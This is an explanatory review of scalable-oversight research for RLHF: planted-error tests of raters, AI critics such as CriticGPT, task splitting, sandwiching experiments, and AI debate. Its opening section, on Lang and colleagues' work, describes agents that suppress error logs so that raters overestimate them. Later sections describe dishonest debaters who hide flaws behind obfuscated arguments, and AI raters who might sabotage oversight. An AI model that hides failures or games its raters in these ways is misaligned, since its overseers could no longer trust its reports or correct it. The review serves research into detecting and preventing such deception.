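An AI agent may run hundreds of commands and then give the rater a short log or summary. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed what a policy learns through RLHF when raters see only part of what it did. The rater in their model is otherwise close to ideal. The rater forms a belief about what happened from the visible part, estimates how good that was, and tends to prefer whichever attempt seems better.

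In one example, an agent has to install graphics drivers and then CUDA, a software package for running programs on graphics cards. Installing the drivers adds 1 point. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The agent can also suppress error messages, so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. Hiding a failure subtracts 1 more point because the user dislikes not being told about it. If the log shows only the driver installation, the rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there or hid a failed CUDA installation.

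Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time, and the rater thinks a silent log has a 50% chance of hiding a failure.

| What the agent does after installing the drivers | True average value | Average value as the rater sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Installs CUDA and logs any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

The rater values a visible failure at −4, which is accurate. A silent log could mean that the agent stopped, worth 1, or that it hid a failure, worth −5. The rater considers these equally likely, so values the log at −2. Hiding a failure therefore raises the rater's valuation by 2 points but makes the outcome 1 point worse for the user. The agent gains from hiding failures as long as the rater thinks the probability that a silent log hides one is below 5/6, or about 83%.

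RLHF can also fail when the rater is suspicious. In another example, the agent installs Python and then NumPy, a library for numerical work, and the standard log shows nothing for NumPy if it installs successfully. The agent can produce a long log that proves success, but the user would rather not read it. With a 50% chance of success and a 1-point penalty for the long log, the best choice is the standard installation, but RLHF doesn't select it, however much the rater trusts the standard log. If the rater thinks there is more than a 30% chance that NumPy installed when the log shows nothing, the agent does best by skipping NumPy and letting the rater assume that the work is done. Below 30%, it does best by producing the long log.

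Lang and colleagues prove that these two problems cover every case in which partial observation leads RLHF to a worse policy. They assume that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons. They then compare the policy that looks best to the rater with the policy that really is best. If each policy is best only by its own standard, at least one of the following must be true of the one that looks best:

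- **Deceptive inflation:** it looks better than the truly best policy, and the rater overestimates it more on average.
- **Overjustification:** it is worse than the truly best policy, and the rater underestimates it less on average.

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the policy that is best, so the gap between its apparent and true value must be larger. That gap is the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so the policy that looks best must have a larger average overestimate, a smaller average underestimate, or both.

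The theorem doesn't give the size of the loss. It applies even if the policy doesn't intend to deceive, as long as hiding errors earns more reward. Raters could in principle protect themselves by learning how the policy behaves. Lang and colleagues note that a perfect reasoner who knew this exactly would judge the policy's average value correctly. But real raters don't have this knowledge, and training keeps changing the policy.

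A developer could also correct for what raters can't see. When Lang and colleagues gave the learning algorithm an exact model of what a simulated rater observed and believed, it found the best policy in three of four test cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. The fourth, where it still failed, was the CUDA example in the table. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no number of comparisons can show how much the rater values each version. Developers also don't know real raters' beliefs this precisely. Showing raters the full record avoids these problems, but only if they have time to read it.

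### Testing whether raters can still tell

Raters can agree closely and give confident verdicts whether or not their ratings carry information, so developers need another source of answers for at least some outputs.

One way to test raters is to plant known errors in good outputs and count how many they catch. Even qualified people often catch few. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises three trials that did this with scientific peer reviewers. On average, reviewers found two of eight planted weaknesses in one trial (221 reviewers), about a third of ten major errors in another (203), and 2.6 of nine in the third (522). Short training courses helped only modestly. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) describes a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians checking AI-drafted messages to patients caught between a quarter and a third of the planted errors.

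A rater who rejects everything catches every error, so a test of raters should also measure how often they reject correct outputs. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors to count these false alarms. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both figures for experts who checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct assessments. Since they approved 90% of correct assessments and 56% of incorrect ones, their approval would raise an even chance of being right to about 62%. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest.

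Planted errors may not resemble the ones that matter. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. Together the reviewers caught 93, and the seven they missed were all deletions of information. Litvak doesn't know how closely the planted errors match those in real papers. The mismatch is probably worse in RLHF, because training favours errors that raters miss, while people can only plant errors they think of. A good score on planted errors would then overstate how well raters catch the errors that training produces.

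Planting errors can also change how people judge. On Epping and colleagues' platform, participants learned the right answer after some of the images. When the share of cancerous cells among those images rose from 20% to 50%, participants missed fewer cancerous cells in the other images but raised more false alarms. A developer could use this effect to make raters more alert, but the measured error rates would apply to real work only if the mix of test items stayed the same.

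Developers can also wait to see how an output turns out, such as whether a program crashes in use or a customer returns a product. A persuasive answer can't change a television's resolution. But outcomes may arrive long after training has finished, and they often have several causes. Some failures are never discovered or traced back to the output. Liang and colleagues simulated the consequences of their shopping assistant's advice because exposing people to real ones would have been costly and ethically difficult. They argue that even an inaccurate simulation helps, provided the assistant's answer can't influence it, because raising false hopes then earns the assistant no extra reward.

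When work has no quick outcome to check against, a developer can give a sample to experts without a time limit and compare their conclusions with the original ratings. This shows which mistakes came from haste or lack of knowledge, but not errors that the experts share with the raters or failures missing from the record they receive. Careful reviewers also make mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* reports that an AI agent and a human audit agreed on 86% of 340 statistical claims, and that a third check of the disagreements found errors on both sides. Where experts disagree about what counts as good, as they often do, their review can't provide a single gold label. Developers can't look for such disagreement in many datasets. Jha points out, for example, that only one participant rated each conversation in PRISM.

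Whichever source of answers developers use, they need to apply it to outputs from the newest policy. Rad and colleagues warn that both the true and false positive rates can drift during training. Wen and colleagues' comparison of raters before and after RLHF is a good model for this test, but each repeat needs gold labels for new outputs, and enough of those outputs must be wrong. If 2% of a policy's outputs are wrong, a developer who obtains gold labels for 1,000 outputs will find about 20 errors. If the rater accepted ten of those errors, the 95% interval for the false positive rate runs from 27% to 73%, which is too wide to show whether the rater has got worse.

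## Giving raters AI critics and smaller tasks

When raters miss too many errors, developers can try to help them before replacing them. One option is to add a critic, an AI model that points out flaws for the rater to consider. Another is to split the work into parts that a person can check and then combine the results. A person still gives the verdict with both methods.

### How a critic helps

The critic reads the user's request and the output, then lists possible flaws, usually quoting the passage where each one occurs. The rater checks the comments, discards the wrong ones, adds anything the critic missed and scores the output. For the median function, the critic could usefully point out that the code returns the upper of the two middle values on lists of even length, and suggest 1, 2, 3, 4 as a test. The rater runs the test, gets 3 instead of 2.5, and so confirms a fault they might not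 have thought to look for.

Suppose the critic names this fault 80% of the time and 90% of raters who read the comment confirm it. When the critic misses the fault, 30% of raters notice it, as before. Overall, 78% of raters now catch it. But critics also invent flaws. If the critic invents one in half of correct outputs and raters believe a fifth of these inventions, they wrongly reject 10% of correct outputs. Raters who believe every comment without checking wrongly reject half of correct outputs. Raters may also look less carefully when the critic finds nothing, and then fewer than 30% would notice a fault it missed.

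All this assumes that a named flaw is easier to judge than a whole output. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption on research-level mathematics in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, using an AI judge instead of a person. They measured the probability that the judge ranks a random bad case below a random good one, where guessing gives 0.5. The judge scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 when it only had to decide whether a proposed error was real and serious. The 0.90 figure leaves out errors that nobody proposed.

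In OpenAI's *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), raters wrote as many criticisms of a summary as they could, with or without eight suggestions from a model. With suggestions, they found about 50% more flaws and criticised 78% of the model's summaries, compared with 54% without. The only extra time they took was to write the additional criticisms.

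Raters could write more criticisms without writing better ones, so the researchers also had people write misleading summaries and record the flaw they had planted. Raters found the planted flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The summary writers judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid, about the same share as without help. Because assisted raters wrote more criticisms, valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary and, by the same figures, invalid ones rose from about 0.2 to 0.4.

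Saunders and colleagues also compared how well a model could tell that an answer was flawed with how well it could name the flaw. They found no clear sign that this gap shrank in larger models, and concluded that models may have relevant knowledge that they leave out of their critiques. A rater who sees only the critiques can't use that knowledge.

### Training a critic on planted bugs

Training a critic with RLHF raises the original problem again, because raters have to recognise a good critique. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) partly addressed this by planting errors, as developers do when they test raters. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, described each bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. When they then rated several critiques of the altered code, they already knew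 at least one bug that a good critique should mention. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train a GPT-4 model, producing CriticGPT.

When CriticGPT writes a review, a search procedure generates 28 candidates and picks the one with the highest value of

reward model score + λ × number of passages criticised

where λ (lambda) sets how much the search favours longer reviews. Longer reviews catch more real bugs and also contain more invented or trivial ones. The researchers don't know which balance would give the best training data.

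CriticGPT caught many more planted bugs than contractors did, although the contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. On naturally occurring bugs, contractors preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments wrote more complete reviews than contractors working alone, but no more complete than CriticGPT's own. They deleted many of its comments and added their own less often, so they mainly filtered its output. The resulting reviews had fewer invented and trivial problems than CriticGPT's, but more than purely human reviews.

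OpenAI also ran a version of CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that one rater had marked "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second rater agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without a critique, second raters lowered the rating that much for only 6% of "flawless" answers. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Those raters had also read the critique, which may have wrongly persuaded some of them.

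McAleese and colleagues evaluated only the reviews. Training one policy with assisted ratings and another without would have cost too much, so they assumed that catching more bugs leads to a better policy. They point out that critics could add consistent biases to the labels. Most of the code was short, and they did not study bugs spread across many lines, which are hard to explain in a comment on one passage.

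Raters who read the same critique may also stop being independent. In a small experiment from *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people used the same AI-written critique to rate a machine learning paper and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. These scores are for only one paper, so the difference may be due to chance.

### Splitting the work into parts

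OpenAI tried the other approach, giving raters smaller tasks, when it trained a model to summarise novels. Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel, and the training books averaged over 100,000 words. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) cut each book into short sections, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each section. The model then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until one summary covered the whole book. At every level, raters compared two summaries of the same short input, and a reward model learned from their choices. Without the splitting, each judgement would have cost more than 50 times as much.

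Two people read each of 40 popular new books and rated the final summaries. The best model's summaries scored 6 out of 7 about 5% of the time, but on average they were much worse than those written by people. The model's full-book summaries also scored lower than its summaries of individual sections, because errors from each level carried over to the next.

Some of the errors came from splitting the text. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater given only that passage could easily have approved this. Wu and colleagues also mention clues in mystery novels that only become important later, and feelings that build up through details too small to include in any chapter summary.

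Programs can fail in the same way. If one function returns a distance in miles and the next expects kilometres, each may match its description, and a rater who checks them separately will approve both. Somebody also has to check how the parts fit together, which may be as hard as judging the whole.

The rule for combining the checks also matters. *Averaging Bias* (2026) splits sentences from summaries into an average of almost five claims each and counts a sentence as faithful only if the source supports every claim. Suppose a rater wrongly rejects 5% of supported claims and catches 70% of unsupported ones. Under this rule, the rater rejects 23% of fully supported five-claim sentences and accepts 24% of those with one unsupported claim. Allowing one rejected claim per sentence means the rater rejects only 2% of the fully supported sentences but accepts 87% of those with one unsupported claim.

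In 2018, Jan Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling, a broader approach that includes both critics and smaller tasks. Developers first train models on tasks that people can judge unaided. These models then help people judge harder tasks, and the models trained on those judgements help with harder tasks still. Wu and colleagues' work fits this description because raters use the summaries at one level to judge those at the next. CriticGPT is a single step of this process, and its developers don't know when a second step would be worthwhile.

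*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested further levels of critique with 32 people. On school mathematics questions, participants were right 66% of the time on their own, 83% after comparing two other people's answers, and 91% after also comparing two critiques of those answers. Part of the gain reflects the work that had gone into each question by then. For the same total effort, the extra level beat a majority vote among critiques by only 0 to 4 percentage points across five tests. When AI models wrote the answers and critiques, a third level seemed to lower accuracy slightly. With the larger model on harder mathematics questions, accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, a difference of about three questions.

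### The sandwiching test

Researchers can only measure whether helping raters works if somebody knows the right answers. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra, an AI safety researcher, proposed choosing tasks on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less reliable than experts. Non-experts try to get good results from the model without expert help, and experts then score the results. This is called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between that of the two groups.

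Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a simplified version with known answers in place of the experts. Participants could chat with a model while answering multiple-choice questions, either from specialised exams or, with a 5-minute limit, about a 5,000-word story.

| | Exam questions | Timed reading |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
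| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the model did better than either did alone, and closed 55% of the gap between unassisted people and experts on the exams and 63% on the reading task. Participants found ways to check the model. On the reading task, they asked it for quotations, which they could look up in the story. On the exams, they asked whether each option was true, each time in a new conversation, to see whether its answers were consistent.

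Each result comes from only four people and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues excluded a fifth participant from each task for scoring too well without help (84% on the exams and 89% on the reading). Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, which raters of new work can't do, although their accuracy hardly improved over time. Even when the four assisted participants' combined confidence in an answer reached the 99% maximum, they were right only 81% of the time on the exams and 88% on the reading.

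In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) used sandwiching to test a method that splits up the request instead of the output. Before an AI model builds a website, it asks the user a series of small multiple-choice or ranking questions, organised as a tree, and writes a specification from the answers. With GPT-5, the specifications met 67% of the user's requirements, compared with 50% after an ordinary conversation. The largest reported improvement was 54%, for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared with ordinary conversation. But with that model, ordinary conversation did worse than no conversation, and the improvement over no conversation was 19%. The users in these tests were simulated and had the target specification in their instructions, whereas real beginners may not recognise the right option.

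### Raters who defer to the assistant

An AI assistant can raise raters' average accuracy while making them worse at catching its mistakes. Sophie Bridgers of Google DeepMind explains in a talk, *Scalable Oversight*, that researchers can detect this by separating the cases where the assistant is right from those where it is wrong. Raters trust the assistant too much if they do worse with its help than without it when it is wrong, and too little if they still make mistakes when it is right.

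In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this on 1,918 factual sentences from Gemini's answers. Their AI fact-checker split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, taking the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

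The AI fact-checker was more accurate than the raters overall. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of raters was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore used the raters' verdicts on those 280 sentences and the AI's verdicts on the rest.

| Who decides | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| One rater | 75.1% |
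| Majority of raters | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, but raters decide the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with evidence for the raters | 91.3% |

The raters were 10.8 points better than the AI on about 15% of the sentences, which accounts for the overall gain of 1.6 points. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain, so the gain may be slightly overstated, but other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone.

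They then tried nine ways of showing the fact-checker's work to raters. Only one, the search results with selected quotations, clearly improved accuracy on the uncertain sentences. When the AI's verdict, which raters didn't see, was right, this evidence raised their accuracy from 71% to 79%. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than without help. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than without help. Showing raters two opposing arguments, a simple form of debate, avoided that harm but didn't improve accuracy.

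Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that raters could be "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation and always defer to it. Something similar can happen when raters start from an AI's label and correct it. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) cites evidence that such labels can lower people's accuracy when the AI is wrong.

In a later round, showing evidence made no detectable difference, and the full display with verdicts and confidence made raters worse. The same pool of raters had become better at fact-checking by then, with an individual accuracy of 82.7% without help. Practice may also explain part of the gain that Jain and colleagues attribute to evidence. Many of the raters behind the 91.3% in the table had already taken part in earlier rounds, whereas the 89.3% comes from the first round. In the last round, splitting the sentences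 between the AI and unassisted raters gave 90.3%, even with fewer ratings per sentence.

### Reviewing court judgments

If a person who is sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can rule for the creditor by default after checking that the paperwork meets the legal requirements. In Los Angeles, court attorneys have about four minutes per case. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) audited 188 cases that the court had approved and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

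The researchers built an assistant that labels each of seven requirements as met or not met and links its explanation to quotations from the case files. Software checks that the quotations appear in the files. The researchers then trained 66 law students to review cases and randomly assigned them to work with or without the assistant. Each student reviewed 12 cases and had up to 10 minutes per case. The gold label was the majority view of three trained annotators.

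| Requirement | Student alone | AI alone | Student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last payment date and time limit for suing | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Chain of ownership of the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Evidence of agreement to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |
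| Average | 88.4% | 92.7% | 93.7% |

Students with the assistant were 5.3 points more accurate than those without it and spent 26% less time per requirement. They also scored higher than the AI alone on six of the seven requirements, but only by one to three points, and the study doesn't show that this advantage is statistically significant.

Only 89 of the 1,428 requirements that each group checked were defective, so approving everything would have scored 93.8%. The error rates on defective and sound requirements are therefore more informative than the average score. By the study's rounded figures, unassisted students accepted 25% of defective requirements and rejected 11% of sound ones, while assisted students accepted 16% and rejected 6%. The largest improvement was in spotting mismatched amounts, where assisted students caught 17 of 18 defects and unassisted students caught 11.

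The students corrected most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some on points that unassisted students got right. Quotations probably limited the harm, because a student can check a date on the cited page faster than they can search 55 pages for it. Quotations help less when the assistant overlooks a document, because the student still has to search for it. Court staff have more experience than the students but less time, so results in a real court could be better or worse.

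### When the pair beats both

A 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Jain and colleagues cite, found that people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. There are exceptions. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) reports that in a 2024 study of how people appraise medical evidence, human-AI pairs reached 89% to 96% accuracy and beat both people and AI working alone.

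A simple calculation shows why this is hard. Let a be the AI's accuracy, k the share of its right answers that the pair keeps, and c the share of its wrong answers that the pair corrects. Then

accuracy of the pair = a × k + (1 − a) × c

and the pair beats the AI only if c / (1 − k) is greater than a / (1 − a). In other words, the person has to correct the AI's mistakes more often than they spoil its right answers, by a factor equal to the AI's odds of being right.

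In Google DeepMind's study, raters with evidence were right on 64.0% of the uncertain sentences where the AI was wrong, and wrong on 20.7% of those where it was right. The ratio of these two rates is 3.1, and raters improve on the AI's accuracy only if this ratio exceeds the AI's odds of being right. Those odds were 1.5 on the uncertain sentences, so the raters improved accuracy there. Across all the sentences, the odds were 7.1, and if the raters had reviewed everything with the same error rates, accuracy would have fallen from 88% to 77%. They would probably do better on easier sentences, but the ratio they need also rises quickly as the AI improves, and it has to exceed 49 when the AI is right 98% of the time.

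Human raters can therefore help developers most on cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. This only works if the AI has low confidence in those cases, because its confident mistakes won't be sent to a rater. Raters also need some way to catch mistakes that the AI can't, such as looking up a quotation or knowing something about the subject.

Human raters may still be useful even if they don't raise overall accuracy. The people who reviewed CriticGPT's critiques found no more bugs than it did, but they removed false complaints that could have penalised good code. Jain and colleagues also argue that the errors of people and AI together may be harder for a policy to exploit than those of either alone, and that developers shouldn't rely entirely on AI raters because they might one day sabotage the process. A rater who always accepts the assistant's verdict provides neither of these two benefits.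 Jain and colleagues didn't test for them in their experiments, and they wouldn't show up in an accuracy score on ordinary outputs.

AI can also reduce how much work reaches experts. Nie and colleagues built a system that splits a mathematical solution into smaller and smaller pieces, looks for errors in each, then checks every proposed error in a second step. It rejects a solution if any serious error survives that check, and experts review the rest. On research-level problems, with thresholds set to lose at most 5% of valid solutions, it rejected 58% of invalid ones, compared with 36% when the same AI model voted repeatedly on whole solutions. If 5% of solutions are valid, experts would review about 9 solutions for each valid one they receive, instead of 14 with voting or 20 with no filter.

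But most of those 9 are still wrong, with errors that the AI missed. If experts tend to miss the same errors, their false positive rate on these solutions will be higher than on a random sample, so a developer has to measure that rate after the filter is in place.

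## Having two AI systems argue before a human judge

A critic can invent flaws, and a rater who can't check them may believe the critic. Debate lets a second AI system dispute the critic's claims. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems this way so that people could supervise work they couldn't judge unaided.

In the debate game, two systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which system "said the most useful true thing". The game is zero-sum, and the judge's verdict, or a reward model's prediction of it, becomes the training reward. After training, the system can answer questions without a debate.

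Suppose two AI systems debate where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other proposes Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. The second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. If the first has no reply, it concedes and Bali wins. The judge may not have thought of the passport or known about the express service, but can look up how long it takes. The debate doesn't cover other considerations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's summers, but if both systems choose their strongest points, a single line of argument is evidence about all the others they could have pursued.

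Irving and colleagues' central assumption is that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If so, honesty is the best strategy, because a false statement gives the opponent an easy way to win. They say that only experiments can show whether the assumption holds in a particular setting.

A good debate can also greatly reduce the judge's work. Suppose a debater states how many prime numbers there are below 1,048,576 (2^20). Checking this directly means testing about a million numbers. To avoid this, the debater also gives separate counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, either the two counts don't add up to it, which the judge can see, or at least one of them is wrong, and the opponent identifies which. The debater then splits that half in the same way. After 20 rounds, the two sides disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can test.

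In complexity theory, a judge limited to short calculations can check answers to problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify. If two perfect debaters argue before the same judge, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. Irving and colleagues present this as an analogy, since real models don't play perfectly and real judges make mistakes.

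Their only experiment used an image classifier as the judge. Two programs revealed a few pixels of an image to argue about which handwritten digit it showed. They could choose the pixels but couldn't lie about them. With six pixels revealed, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

### Flaws that neither side can find

In the debate about primes, the opponent has to know which half of the count is wrong. In 2020 Beth Barnes described how a dishonest debater can prevent this by splitting an easy question into parts so difficult that the opponent knows there is an error but can't find it. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

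If a debater claims that 8,051 is prime, the opponent can refute this by pointing to the factor 83. But suppose the number has several hundred digits and is the product of two huge primes. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides all possible factors up to its square root into ten ranges, and says that none of them contains a factor. Both systems can quickly find out with a standard test that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The opponent therefore has to guess which range contains a factor, then guess a smaller range within it, and so on. If each guess has a one in ten chance of being right, the chance that the first three are all right is one in a thousand. The judge will probably end up checking a range that contains no factor and side with the dishonest debater.

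Here the opponent could show the judge the quick test. But an argument about a large program can hide an error in the same way when no such test exists. Obfuscated arguments appeared in Barnes's experiments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed debates that an honest system can win with a feasible amount of computation, even against an opponent with vastly more. The drawback is that debaters have to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a program, they would have to document every part thoroughly enough to answer any plausible objection in advance.

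*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) kept the short debates and changed the roles. One system, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, states how likely each subclaim is to be true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. They repeat this with ever smaller claims until a person can check the one that remains. If the prover gets the direction right, it earns a reward proportional to the estimator's error.

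The estimator therefore doesn't have to find the flaw. In the example with ten ranges, it can be certain that the number isn't prime and still give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. These probabilities are consistent because exactly one range contains the factor. The prover doesn't know which one either, so it can only pick a range and say that 90% is too low. The prover will usually be right, but the estimator's error is only 10 percentage points. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error shrinks to about 1 point, so the prover earns very little.

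Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can hold down a dishonest prover's average reward with computation comparable to the prover's own. But an estimator can also defeat a correct argument by giving slightly low probabilities to many subclaims. To win, an honest prover needs a stable argument. If each subclaim's answer changes with a probability of at most ε (epsilon), then stability with parameter ρ (rho) means that

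probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

Suppose two-thirds of published studies find that a drug works. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn that majority, which gives a ρ of 4. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because a 1% chance of error in each step can add up to a 10% chance that the conclusion is wrong.

An honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels of splitting. With three levels, this is 1/256 when ρ is 4 and 1/10,000 when ρ is 10. Long chains of reasoning in which every step must hold therefore bring the prover almost no reward, and the method rejects correct arguments that nobody can put into a more stable form. The guaranteed limit on the estimator's work grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round, so the prover can split a claim into only a few parts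 at a time.

The July 2026 version of the proof corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier version. The theorem assumes that the final human judgement is correct. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained language models in a working version of the game. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory but still describe problems with the game's incentives.

### Early experiments and the hidden text

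In two early experiments with people, both from 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that one or two rounds of debate didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. Researchers then tried hiding the text from the judge. In the setup Julian Michael describes in *Empirical Progress on Debate*, the debaters have read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and can show the judge certified quotations from it. Debate is compared with consultancy, in which a single consultant argues for one answer, which is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for RLHF because the judge hears only one side.

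*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reported that judges who couldn't see the text were more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but only when the debaters were people, because GPT-4 wasn't good enough at debating. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues reported gains with stronger language models, and found that judges became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that when AI judges could see all the evidence, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Earlier attempts to train debaters hadn't significantly improved judges' accuracy, but *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported a gain of 4 percentage points.

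The judges in these studies couldn't see the text, so some of the benefit came from debaters finding the relevant passages for them. That part of the benefit doesn't show that debate helps people evaluate reasoning. Finding passages is still useful when a rater has only three minutes to read a long article or sees only a short log of an agent's work. But a rater who has all the evidence and can't follow the argument needs help with the reasoning.

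Consultancy may also be too weak a baseline. It forces the model to defend a wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary policy doesn't have to do, so debate's improvement over consultancy may overstate its improvement over RLHF.

### Debates about unfamiliar facts

In October 2026 two research groups reported experiments with hundreds of human judges. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with 507 people. They hid no text from the judges, and the debaters' only advantage was that they knew more.

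The researchers chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They wrote 100 pairs of statements about these subjects, with one true and one false statement in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposing statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn. Each participant chose a statement, read one debate and chose again. About half started with a mistaken general belief that made the false statement more plausible. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is likely to reject a true statement about a US policy that restricted them.

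In the consultancy experiment, one copy of Claude argued for either the true or the false statement, and participants could question it.

| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related point | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Debate, then discussion among people | 52.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with two AI systems | 50.5% | 57.1% |
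| Debate, majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Only the gains from debate with a single judge and from the two kinds of voting were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

Judging from the percentages, about 92 people took part in the single-judge debate experiment and 80 in consultancy. The debate group started well below the others, so part of its 16-point rise may have come from a starting score that was low by chance. In groups this small, chance could also explain the gap between the final scores of 57.6% for debate and 48.8% for consultancy. But people in the discussion experiment read a debate before they talked, and their accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after the reading alone. A low starting score can't explain that rise, although it wasn't significant after correction. Debate probably helps people with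 this kind of question, but the study can't show precisely how much.

Accuracy was 62.2% after people talked to each other, which was no improvement. Voting did better, but the voting figures regroup answers from the other debate experiments, so they aren't independent evidence. Weighting votes by confidence makes sense because people had some idea of when they were right. Among judgements with a stated confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75% were correct, but only 28% of judgements reached that level.

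The results for AI judges were mixed. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2 improved in accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop just short of statistical significance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. The larger models probably knew many of the facts already, so they had little to learn from the debates.

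Carro and colleagues also let panels of AI judges with different starting beliefs discuss the debates. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong ones 8.6%. In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8%. Mixing models may help, but the judges in the mixed panels also had different invented personalities, which could explain the difference instead.

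The researchers wrote the statements themselves and didn't have specialists check them. The questions are also about single facts, whereas raters often have to follow long arguments or find a mistake in a program.

### Rhetoric that moves verdicts

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) tested whether debaters can win votes through presentation. Each of 369 participants judged one debate about a detective mystery that they hadn't read. One AI system accused the real culprit, and the other accused an innocent person, chosen because readers had often suspected them. Each side had three turns and had to stick to the facts of the story. Participants earned a bonus for picking the culprit.

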